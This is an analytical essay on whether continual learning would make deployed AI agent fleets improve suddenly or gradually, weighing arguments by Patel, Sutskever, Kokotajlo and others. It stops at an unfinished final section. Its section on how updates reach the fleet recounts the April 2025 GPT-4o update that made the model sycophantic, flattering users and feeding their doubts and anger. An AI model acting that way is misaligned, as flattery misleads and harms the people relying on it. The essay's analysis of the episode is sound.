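# Sudden gains from giving on-the-job learning to AI agents already in use

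## How AI agents are deployed, and what they lack

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model reads the assignment, takes an action such as running a command or searching a company's files, reads the result, and chooses the next action, continuing until the task ends or it reaches a limit. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and query databases. Most of these agents carry over little from one job to the next, even after a month of work for the same company, apart from what they or their users have written down.

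Deployed AI agents lack continual learning, also called on-the-job learning, which is the ability to make lasting changes based on experience during use without losing existing abilities. Because a developer can replace the model behind many agents at once, some writers expect all of those agents to suddenly become more useful when a version that learns this way is released. Others expect early versions to be weak and improve slowly, and some think agents already get most of the benefit from the notes they keep.

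### One model, many copies

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units in which every connection carries a number. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output becomes useful. Since 2024 developers have also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once a developer releases a model, its weights stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and a chatbot that seems to remember someone is looking up notes in a separate database.

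An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or for one user. If ten thousand people use the same model at once, each has their own instance, with identical weights but different text to process. All the instances of a model or product in use at a given time make up its deployed fleet.

Providers have a financial reason to keep the weights identical. Serving many requests together on the same weights, called batching, makes a large model cheap to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese system, makes full use of its chips only when it is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company with its own version of the weights could generate that much traffic, but one person with a private version might need a hundred times as much computing for the same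 work.

Changing the weights often is also expensive and risky. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), each update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and it may damage what the model already knows. The paper concludes that a deployed agent is, in practice, as capable on its last day as on its first. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company that makes memory software for agents with fixed weights, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the providers' own documents confirm that the weights stay fixed. Chan notes in a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI also assume a single base model that does not change.

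### How an update reaches the fleet

AI agents therefore improve through new releases. A developer trains a new version, tests it, and replaces the old one with it. Whether a particular agent gets the new version depends on how its owner has set it up.

Some businesses specify the exact model version they use. Each Claude model has an identifier, and according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind an existing identifier and releases improved versions under new ones. Changes to the surrounding software, such as safety filters and request routing, can still cause small differences in behaviour. But a business that has written one identifier into its product will keep running that model until somebody edits the setting or Anthropic retires the model.

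Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an intermediate case. Users can choose a general name such as "opus", which points to a recommended version and moves to newer ones over time. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists several ways these updates are uneven. In late 2026, "opus" pointed to Opus 5.5 for people who bought access directly from Anthropic, but to the older Opus 4.6 for those who used Microsoft's Foundry service. A saved session usually keeps its old model when resumed. Administrators can restrict which models their staff may pick. Fable, the most capable line, was not the default on any plan, so users had to select it themselves.

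At the other end, when an app's maker chooses the model for everyone, one update can reach nearly the whole fleet in days. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The service had hundreds of millions of users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and none of them had to install anything. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fed their anger. Earlier trials with a small number of users had looked good. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

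The episode is the clearest public example of a change in one set of weights changing the behaviour of a whole service. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in full as soon as the new weights went live, because it came from training that OpenAI had already done. An update that gives agents the ability to learn would be different, because the results of that learning may take time to appear. If each agent then changes its own weights, the agents will no longer be identical copies, which will make quick updates and efficient batching harder.

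### What counts as continual learning

Plenty of systems change a little as people use them, so the term needs a test. An agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- it constantly undergoes lasting updates while in use;
- it learns useful new knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates;
- it does not catastrophically forget abilities it already had.

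Whether an agent undergoes any lasting updates is close to a yes-or-no question, but the rest of the test is a matter of degree. An agent that needs a thousand examples to learn what a new employee learns from two is learning, but poorly. How long an update must last also varies, because a lesson has to survive only as long as it is useful, which may be the length of a six-month project.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network spreads what it knows across the same weights, so training on one subject can suddenly and almost completely overwrite another. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large modern models. Developers work around it by mixing old training material in with the new. Transformer compares a model without continual learning to a driver who could learn parallel parking only by going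 back to the first day of driving school. The third condition allows some forgetting, since people get rusty too, but it rules out an agent that masters one client's accounts and loses its general competence at arithmetic.

Updates can go to five parts of an agent:

- The weights. A developer can train further on records of the agent's work, adjusting either the whole network or a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the frozen ones.
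- The context window, which is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation, the results of its actions so far.
- Memory banks. These are stores outside the model, often plain files of notes, from which the agent fetches whatever seems relevant into its context.
- The scaffold, meaning the ordinary program code around the model that decides when to call it, how to split up a job and what to check.
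- Tools, such as a database connection or a script that the agent has written for itself and kept.

Most current agents already receive some updates of the last four types. A coding agent that adds a line to its project's notes file after a failed attempt is learning continually in a weak sense. The disagreement over sudden gains is mostly about how much stronger the effect would be if the learning went further, especially if it updated the model's weights.

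*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ways an agent can retain experience: in its context or in its weights. Keeping experience in the context requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent can use it on its very next task. But old and new experience must share a context window of fixed size, and the model has to process all that text again each time it works. Training experience into the weights takes up no room in the context, but it takes more computation, and an update that helps with one task can make the agent worse at others. In tests on a small open model, keeping past attempts in context brought the larger gain by itself, and training the weights as well added a little more.

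Where a lesson is stored also affects who benefits from it. A way round a fault in a popular piece of accounting software can help agents on many other jobs, while knowing that one firm's finance director wants every figure in thousands is useful mainly at that firm. Pooling means merging what separate instances have learned into one shared model or memory. Written notes are easy to pool. Tablan and colleagues built a memory system in which a lesson stored by one agent becomes available to every agent connected to the same store. Patel considers merging many users' separately trained weights a harder technical problem than training one user's, though he expects developers to solve it.

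### The saxophone

Agents can already keep notes, and notes are easy to share. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel uses a thought experiment about music lessons to explain what is still missing. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker with no practice. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions. Patel thinks no student could learn to play this way, however refined the instructions became.

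In his later essay, Patel imagines an endless line of students outside the music room, and the students write the notes themselves. The hundredth student has notes from ninety-nine attempts but has still never played the instrument. Each student stands for a fresh session, the notes for the memory bank, and practice for a change in the weights. Patel argues that at some point the experience has to go into the brain, and he thinks the same is true of much of what AI systems will need to learn in workplaces.

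He supports the analogy with examples from his own work. When he writes an essay with a model paragraph by paragraph, its first suggestions are bad. It starts to make good ones after he has rewritten several, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. He also describes Claude Code undoing a hard-won improvement to a program because it had condensed a long session into a summary that left out the reason for the change.

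The lost reason is the weaker case, because it could have gone into a sentence, so that failure may call only for better summaries. The editor's taste is closer to the saxophone, because the editor could not easily write it down either. But the saxophone analogy somewhat overstates the limits of notes. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill, while much office work consists of rules, facts and preferences that people do pass on in writing. A language model that opens a notes file has also already trained on a vast amount of related work, which makes it more like an experienced musician reading a new score than a child picking up a saxophone for the first time. Patel himself acknowledges that summaries work better in software engineering, which is mostly text. The example does show that some skills may not fit into notes. The size of any jump depends on how much paid work requires such skills,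 which is an empirical question.

### Overhangs, discontinuities, and two kinds of gain

An overhang is a stock of some resource that has built up unused and can be put to use at once when a missing ingredient arrives. If a school has bought a laptop for every pupil but has no internet connection, hundreds of laptops will become far more useful on the day it gets one. Discussions of AI first used the term for computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies it to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. Once the software is written, many such systems could be running almost immediately. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems start out rare. With continual learning, the existing stock would be the agents already at work, and the missing ingredient would be the ability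 to learn.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives this example. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large.

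The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, scores 2,085 years on this scale for the speed of a short message. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that news from New York to London had previously gone by ship and taken over a week, while the cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. An invention can be an enormous jump on one measure and no progress on another, and this may also apply to the "huge discontinuity" Patel predicts in the value of AI models once they can learn continually.

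The remaining distinction is between stock gains and flow gains, which differ in timing. A stock gain is fully present when the update is switched on. If a phone update lets the camera take pictures in the dark, for example, the first photograph that night is as good as any later one. A flow gain builds up with experience after the update is switched on. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary is no better on the first day but noticeably better after a few weeks of typing. Continual learning need not produce only flow gains, because an agent might start with lessons its developer had already gathered from earlier work, or learn so quickly that it improves noticeably in a single afternoon.

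Uptake, the share of users, or of their work, that an available upgrade actually reaches, limits both. As a rough sum, the average improvement across all the work that agents do, at time *t* after release, is

uptake × (stock gain + flow gain by time *t*).

Suppose an update makes agents 10 percent more useful on the first day and reaches 30 percent of their work. Their average usefulness across all their work then rises by 3 percent. If the flow gain later adds another 40 percentage points and uptake climbs to 80 percent, the average will be 40 percent above its starting level, but this takes months or years. A fast jump requires the sum of the first-day gain and the flow gain to be large early on, while uptake is also high.

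If an update gives deployed agents a lasting ability to learn, do they all improve at once, and by how much?

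## The case for a sudden jump

Patel (2025) expects AI agents to improve enormously soon after they gain on-the-job learning. His essay was mainly meant to explain why he thought AI would transform the economy later than many of his podcast guests did. He argued that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because an agent that cannot build up an understanding of a workplace cannot replace the people who have one. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

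The same reasoning leads Patel to predict a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn on the job. AI systems would be doing different jobs all over the economy, each learning from its job as a human employee does. Unlike human employees, they could combine what they had learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thinks such a system might quickly function as a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without further algorithmic progress.

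An agent that remembers its corrections gets better at its own job, so an employer could benefit a lot even if agents didn't share what they learned. But only an agent that also receives lessons from a million others gets better at jobs it has never done, and the "explosion" depends on that sharing.

### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, described a similar future in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He objected to the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which people often use for a finished system that can already do every job. Humans would fail that test, he said, because they have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn the rest as they go. He instead imagines "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a brilliant student who knows little and could be sent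 off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

Patel then raised the idea of merged copies and asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever did not use that term in his answer. He thought rapid economic growth was likely because there would be strong pressure to employ workers that learn quickly, but he could not tell how rapid it would be. He said that the world is very big, that different parts of it move at different speeds, and that regulation might slow the technology in some countries. He expected systems that learn as well as people in 5 to 20 years.

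Sutskever's picture of an AI as a gifted fifteen-year-old supports the importance of learning more than it supports a sudden jump. A fifteen-year-old is not a useful doctor on the first day, so most of the gain comes after release. That gain might still come very fast by human standards. Zvi points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that an American doctor trains through college, four years of medical school and four years of residency. If an AI covered the same ground in a month and could then share what it had learned with every other copy, the change would seem sudden to most hospitals.

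### Six premises

Neither Patel nor Sutskever sets the argument out step by step. It rests on six premises:

1. Today's agents lack lasting learning.
2. That lack is what holds down their value.
3. Very many instances are already running, with access and customers in place.
4. The ability to learn will ship as an update to a shared model.
5. Every copy will get it at once.
6. The copies can merge what they learn.

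Premise 1 is the least controversial, at least as a claim about weights, which stay fixed between releases. A forum post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can recall their past and follow a conversation but cannot form new memories. A model's weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and its context window can hold a 300-page book, but nothing moves from the context window to the weights. The post uses "overhang" to mean these two strong but unconnected memories within each model, not the many agents already in use. If agents' notes files already amount to lasting learning, then premise 1 is false in the sense that matters, and the update will add much less.

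Patel's evidence for premise 2 comes from his own business. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at such work. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Patel rated them perhaps seven out of ten at finding clips. He was still hiring people, because he could coach a person to do the job better but could not coach a model. This is some evidence that higher starting ability does not make up for a lack of learning, though it comes from one employer in one trade.

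People use agents for most steps of AI research, and together they gather experience much faster than any one person can. But according to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the agents have not become as good at running a whole project as capable researchers do after years of practice.

Amodei disagreed with Patel about how much this matters. He said customers who use Claude Code rarely complain that the model has not worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that in programming the code itself is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if reading the record is enough, the model has done its learning in the context window. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on Patel's essay that he thought agents failed at most useful tasks for reasons other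 than a lack of on-the-job learning, such as being confused or bad at working through many steps. If he is right, agents would still fail for those reasons after an update that let them learn on the job. The size of the jump therefore depends more on premise 2 than on any other premise.

Premise 3 explains why the change could be large across the whole economy. Getting an AI product into a big company takes time. Amodei described managers who have to justify spending $50 million on Claude Code, explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to bring it to 3,000 developers. An update to an agent that the company already uses skips most of this, because the contract, passwords and permissions are already in place. The jump should also be bigger the longer the ability takes to arrive, since more agents will be at work by then. If few agents were in place, on-the-job learning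 would spread at the ordinary speed of a new product.

But premises 2 and 3 are in tension. The less agents are worth without lasting learning, the less reason companies have to install them, and the fewer there will be to upgrade. Patel himself wrote in 2025 that the largest American companies were not using language models to transform how they worked, and he blamed the models rather than stodgy managers. Both premises can hold only if agents are useful enough for companies to adopt them widely as assistants but not useful enough to fill a job. Many chatbots and coding agents probably fit that description, but this combined claim is narrower than either premise alone.

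The main reason to believe premise 4 is that developers have delivered earlier improvements in this way. Zvi quotes a reply in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that the lack of on-the-job learning felt like a limitation that holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick", and gave the training method behind reasoning models as an example. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, learning in the weights will probably be used first where a developer can compute an update offline and share it among many users, which is close to what the premise requires.

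The update might be harder to make than that. The forum post's most promising candidates are Titans and Hope, two designs from Google researchers that change a model's internal structure so that parts of it can adjust their own weights during use. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch on the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. A developer could still build a new model this way and swap it in for the old one, and customers would hardly notice the difference. If each customer needed a separate set of weights, which would cost more to serve, developers might sell on-the-job learning to their largest clients first. That would produce a series of smaller jumps at different companies.

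Premise 5 follows from the fact that copies of a model are identical. In human organisations, skill spreads slowly because someone has to teach each new person, sometimes for decades. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he gave only 25 percent confidence, Patel argues that once one AI has a skill, adding another worker with that skill costs only the computing power to run it. In the GPT-4o episode, a change reached a whole service in about a day. Businesses that fix the exact version of their model would get the gain later. If half of all agents stayed on older models for a year, half of the jump would come a year late. If the benefit was a flow gain, even copies updated at once might have to wait for most of it.

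Premise 6 could make up for that delay. If a million instances each work for one hour, they gather as many hours of experience as a full-time employee does in about 500 years. Much of it would be repetitive, and Sutskever expects diminishing returns from making more copies of the same mind, but even a small fraction would be more than any person could collect. Patel compares this to how Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. He suggests future systems could do it more efficiently by sharing written summaries, passing each other their internal representations, or editing particular lessons directly into the weights. If the copies could not merge, each would have to learn its job separately, as people do. Companies would still gain millions of quick learners, and the agents might well be worth far more than before, but no single system would know every job.

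### An explosion without AI researchers

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that an AI good enough at designing AI would build a better successor, which would design a better one still, with each round faster than the last. Patel calls this a "software only singularity" and thinks his scenario could happen without it. In the Sutskever interview, he said that a very efficient learner might become as good as Sutskever at machine learning research and improve its own algorithm. Even if that never happened, copies of the learner could spread through the economy, learn every skill a person could learn, and merge those skills.

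When AI does AI research, the method of learning keeps getting better, and a developer could run the whole process inside its own data centres. In Patel's scenario, the method can stay as it was at release while the store of learned skills grows, much as a person's competence may grow a great deal over a career while their natural talent changes little. Those skills come from real jobs, so the process needs customers, and its speed depends on how much work they hand over.

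Patel thinks no further research is necessary because human learning is already good enough to master any one job. People are limited because they have only one working life and cannot copy what they know to someone else. A machine that learned no better than a person but did not have those limits could be an accountant, a surgeon and a patent lawyer at once. Its breadth would be superhuman, but even after learning from every surgeon's work, it might still operate no better than the best of them. It could also combine knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered, although Patel's essay gives no evidence of how much that would be worth.

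Greenblatt's comment on the essay gives a separate reason to expect fast progress. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected the largest AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, equal to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much as a person does from the same amount of experience and computing, the computing power already available would make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt concludes that progress will be slower only if AI learns less from each experience or uses more computing to learn as much. He adds that Patel's rapid route to superintelligence might be slower if learning well takes a great deal of computing.

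Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the opposite order, with AI speeding up AI research before it learns on the job. In a comment on Patel's essay, he put even odds on flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He reasoned that because AI would by then be accelerating research, an advance that seems likely to take until 2032 could come later in the same year as the first superhuman AI programmers. In that case, on-the-job learning would arrive alongside many other improvements, and it would be hard to tell how much of any jump it had caused.

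### The reward for being ahead

In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel considers how competition between AI developers changes once their models learn from use. The developer with the best model attracts more users, who give it harder and more valuable work. Their feedback improves the model, which attracts still more users. Deployment becomes part of training, and the benefits of being ahead grow at an accelerating rate.

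If models learned mainly from use, a developer that held back its best model would lose learning time while it waited. Patel's example is Mythos, which Anthropic used internally from February 2026 and released to the public in June. A rival could release a weaker model sooner and might overtake Anthropic through experience. Patel therefore expects developers to feel pressure to deploy their smartest models earlier.

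He also expects developers to compete for permission to train on customers' sessions. They might subsidise customers who agree, much as Google gives away search, and keep their best models from companies that refuse. Once a model had spent months learning how a company works, changing to another provider would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement, so developers could charge much more.

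These predictions rely on different kinds of lessons. The leader's growing advantage depends on general lessons, which help with many jobs and which the developer can pool into the shared model. A customer's reluctance to leave depends on local lessons, which are useful only in that customer's workplace. If most of what agents learn is local, developers will keep their customers more easily, but the leader will not gain the growing advantage Patel describes.

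When Patel raised the possibility of a runaway leader in November 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said it would be "game set match" if only one model were in wide use, had access to all the data and learned continually. But he did not think the market looked like that. Companies already use several models for coding, as they use several kinds of database, and he expected the benefits of learning from use to differ by field, region and type of customer. Sutskever objected that companies would specialise. One that had spent heavily to make its AI superb at litigation would be hard to displace, because rivals would rather get good at something else. Patel answered that one company could set an instance to learn each job. Sutskever called this argument valid but had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently.

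Pressure to deploy sooner supports the case for a sudden jump by shortening the wait between a discovery and its arrival in millions of agents. But it also makes the first release less impressive, because a developer in a hurry to gather experience has good reason to ship a model that learns badly and fix it later. Patel had already drawn that conclusion in June 2025. He did not expect OpenAI to announce in a livestream that continual learning was solved, because he thought developers would release a broken early version first. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* raised further doubts about a sudden arrival.

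## The case for a gradual rise

Patel published that essay on December 2, 2025, six months after predicting a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models. He still expects an enormous rise within a decade or two, once billions of humanlike AIs can copy and merge what they learn, but he does not think it will come from one invention. The essay describes what he expected to follow the broken early version.

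Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context window. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model can supply the French without any change to its weights. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 did this so well that OpenAI titled its paper on the model *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. But GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text, while current models can take in a million. Models have also become better at understanding what they read, and Patel thinks plenty of progress remains. He expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he thought it would be a real advance, but that learning as well as a person does might take another 5 to 10 years.

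One precedent cannot show that every ability arrives gradually. But even the training method behind reasoning models, Buterin's example of a magic trick and a seeming counterexample, took a while to work. The method sounds simple, since it trains a model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. In his June essay, Patel noted that two years nevertheless passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that researchers spent them on engineering, debugging and discarding other ideas. He thought learning on the job would be harder because he saw no obvious way to fit it into current models.

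Patel also took developers' spending as a sign that they did not expect a quick solution. They were paying other companies to build practice environments, in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. He partly accepted the reply that teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Readers who commented on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site offered other explanations. A developer might want specialised models to sell to rich clients soon. Or enough varied practice might teach models how to learn, in which case the gradual rise has already begun. One reader suggested checking whether models that trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster.

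### Learning comes in degrees

Continual learning is a matter of degree, so it does not have to arrive all at once. Developers can work separately on reducing the number of examples an agent needs and on making it retain what it learns for longer.

Greenblatt's comment on the June essay supports this view. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, could do much the same for an AI. Today's models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt calls these differences quantitative and says that models are improving on both. He thinks that ordinary further training, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve Patel's problems with podcast clips and transcripts, and that no company has yet packaged it as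 an easy feature.

### From monthly updates to daily ones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a gradual rise might happen. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain releases new versions of its model Agent-1 so often that "finishes training" is no longer quite the right phrase. In January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, trains continuously, and every day the company replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

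In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies working as researchers help invent better methods. One method gives the model a memory made of long lists of numbers, which can hold far more than written notes. In another, the model works on a problem for a long time, with tools and help from other copies, and then trains to reach the same result quickly. OpenBrain calls the resulting system Agent-3.

In comments on Patel's two essays, Kokotajlo described developers adding a round of training every month, then every week, then every day, and using more and more data from real work. He called this a "janky" solution that more elegant ones would later replace. In December 2025 he still expected something like it, but thought it would take longer than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted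 pace. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario places in January 2027 would arrive around the end of that year. But the grade covers only 2025, before the scenario's large speed-up from automated research. By August 2026 the group's forecasts had also moved slightly earlier.

The scenario is a guess, but its first steps don't require any new discoveries. Developers already know how to train a model further, and Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has updated one of its models from live use as often as every five hours.

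Updating more often does not make a model learn more from each example, though. Kokotajlo accepts that agents may still need perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person, but argues that a large group of them could make up the difference. If a person becomes good at a task after 100 hours of practice, the agents would need 100,000 hours. Ten thousand copies could gather that in ten hours each, and so learn the task sooner than the person.

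This works only where many copies can practise the same thing. Kokotajlo gives winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Many ordinary jobs have a milder version of the problem. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the training would have to fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need its own training too. If Kokotajlo and Patel are both right, agents that are updated often will learn general skills, such as using spreadsheets, long before they learn how a particular office works.

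Patel and Kokotajlo disagree more sharply about how long the rise would take. Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. Kokotajlo replies that AI only has to speed up ordinary research. If learning on the job is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, he suggests, then a few years from now AI that does nearly all the coding and helps to analyse experiments could cut the remaining 5 to 15 years to between one and three. The ability would still arrive in stages, but companies and governments would have far less time between stages.

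According to *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, agents could gain roughly the same ability to learn on the job without any breakthrough. At the end of each job, an agent writes short notes that stay in its context window for later jobs. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent keeps half of it free for the current job. At ten jobs a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes, condenses them and keeps adding to them. As the gap between releases shrinks to a day or an hour, this process becomes hard to distinguish from continual learning. The post's numbers are illustrative, and the plan depends on models that write good notes.

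### Copying the first success

Patel expects rivals to catch up quickly with any developer that makes initial progress on the problem. People who try the new feature will work out how it operates, and other companies will reproduce it and improve it slightly. Data from chat users and other supposed sources of lasting advantage had done very little to reduce competition, and he saw the three leading companies changing places every month or so. He concedes that Nadella would be right, and it would be "game set match", if a full solution suddenly appeared.

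A rival that copies the learning method does not get what the first model has already learned with it. If the rival ships six months later, its model has six months less experience. That may be why Patel could predict, in his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the benefits of being ahead would grow at an accelerating rate, although in December he had not expected runaway gains. The two predictions are consistent only if extra experience remains valuable for a long time.

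In December he doubted that it would. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suspected that the gains would follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in copies cuts the remaining errors by the same proportion. If that proportion were a fifth, going from a thousand copies to a million would only about halve the errors. A reader commented that many jobs are more varied than consulting, and thought that in AI research even the billionth copy would come across something important.

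Rapid copying and diminishing returns make it less likely that one company will dominate the market, but they do much less to rule out a sudden gain for users. If rivals copy quickly, agents from several companies will improve within months of each other. And if a thousand copies can learn most of what there is to learn about a job, a fleet of a million that pools its lessons could learn it almost at once. The case against a sudden jump for users therefore depends mostly on the early versions being weak.

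### One large release

Users may never see those early versions. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for its own use, citing the danger of releasing Agent-2 and a preference for focusing on research. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring programmers. OpenBrain's staff have seen these improvements arrive daily for months, but the public gets them all at once. In reality, Anthropic's four months of internal use of Mythos created a similar but much smaller gap between staff and the public.

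Holding a model back only delays the release of progress the developer has already made. If progress is steady, a four-month delay produces a jump equal to four months of progress. The jump is larger in the scenario because AI triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research in January, quadruples it in March and makes it ten times as fast by June. The months from January to June add up to a little over two years of ordinary progress. That would make for a startling product launch, but AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial only if it exceeds ten years of progress. Patel expects pressure on developers to release their best models sooner, which would make such jumps smaller.

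These figures measure progress in algorithms, though, and a modest gain in ability can sometimes produce a large gain in usefulness.

### Thresholds

A reader commenting on the December essay largely agrees with Patel that learning will improve by degrees, but argues that automating all of a job as complicated as AI research is worth far more than automating 90 to 99 percent of it. The reader concludes that, in practice, "a threshold will exist" for how good the learning has to be.

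Simple arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose agents do a share *a* of a job and a person does the rest. If the person's part takes as long as it always did, output per person is

1 / (1 − *a*)

times what it was before. At 50 percent, each person produces twice as much, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. At 100 percent, the number of workers no longer limits output, though computing power and demand still do. So a steady improvement in learning could cause a rapid rise in output near the end. The formula gives a steepening curve, however, and it makes a 90 percent agent very valuable already. It does not show that a weak learner is useless.

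A better reason is that weak learning can make an agent harder to use. *When Memories Get Good* notes that ChatGPT's early memory feature stored irrelevant facts, and that some models brought up old notes where they did not belong. A manager who has to check every lesson an agent stores may prefer an agent that stores none. If most customers switch the feature off until its mistakes become rare, it will add almost nothing to their work for several releases. When a release is finally good enough to leave on, much of the deployed fleet could benefit at the same time.

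Different jobs have different thresholds, which would spread the gains over time. An agent that tidies transcripts needs to learn only a few preferences, and its mistakes do little harm, while one that prepares a company's accounts needs to learn more and make fewer mistakes. If learning improves slowly, agents will cross these thresholds one job at a time over several years, and the total gain will rise fairly smoothly even though each job changes abruptly.

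One of Patel's observations suggests that some thresholds could come close together. People in the same profession differ enormously in how much they contribute, and the best produce a disproportionate share of the value. Copies of one model are all roughly equally capable at any given time. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore overstates its value. But when a model matches the top performers, every copy does so at once, and Patel thinks the effect could be explosive.

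Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. That slow rise in usefulness fits gradual progress, but it could also come before a sudden gain at some threshold.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

Patel predicted both a weak first release and a huge discontinuity, so a weak first release would not settle the question. Confident predictions about when continual learning will arrive have not held up well so far. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in December 2025 that it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but in August 2026 Patel still described it as yet to come.

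If the rise is gradual, the time between updates should keep shrinking, and several developers should offer learning features with obvious faults within months of each other. With each release, an agent should need fewer corrections to get a client's preferences right. Companies would hand over work one task at a time. Patel estimates that human-level learning will arrive after 2028. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on it and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, without having automated all knowledge work. In June 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, preceded by increasingly frequent updates.

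If there is a sudden jump, learning features should stay marginal for most of the time before it, with many customers ignoring them or turning them off. Then, within weeks of a single release, agents that companies already use should improve at many unrelated jobs, and managers would probably stop checking whole categories of work. The number of corrections an agent needs would be a good test. A fall from a hundred to fifty to twenty over successive releases would favour the gradual view, while two years near a hundred followed by a drop to two would favour the jump. Researchers would also need to know how the new model performed inside the company that developed it before its release, because months of steady improvement there could look like a single leap in public tests.

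## The case that agents already get most of the benefit by other means

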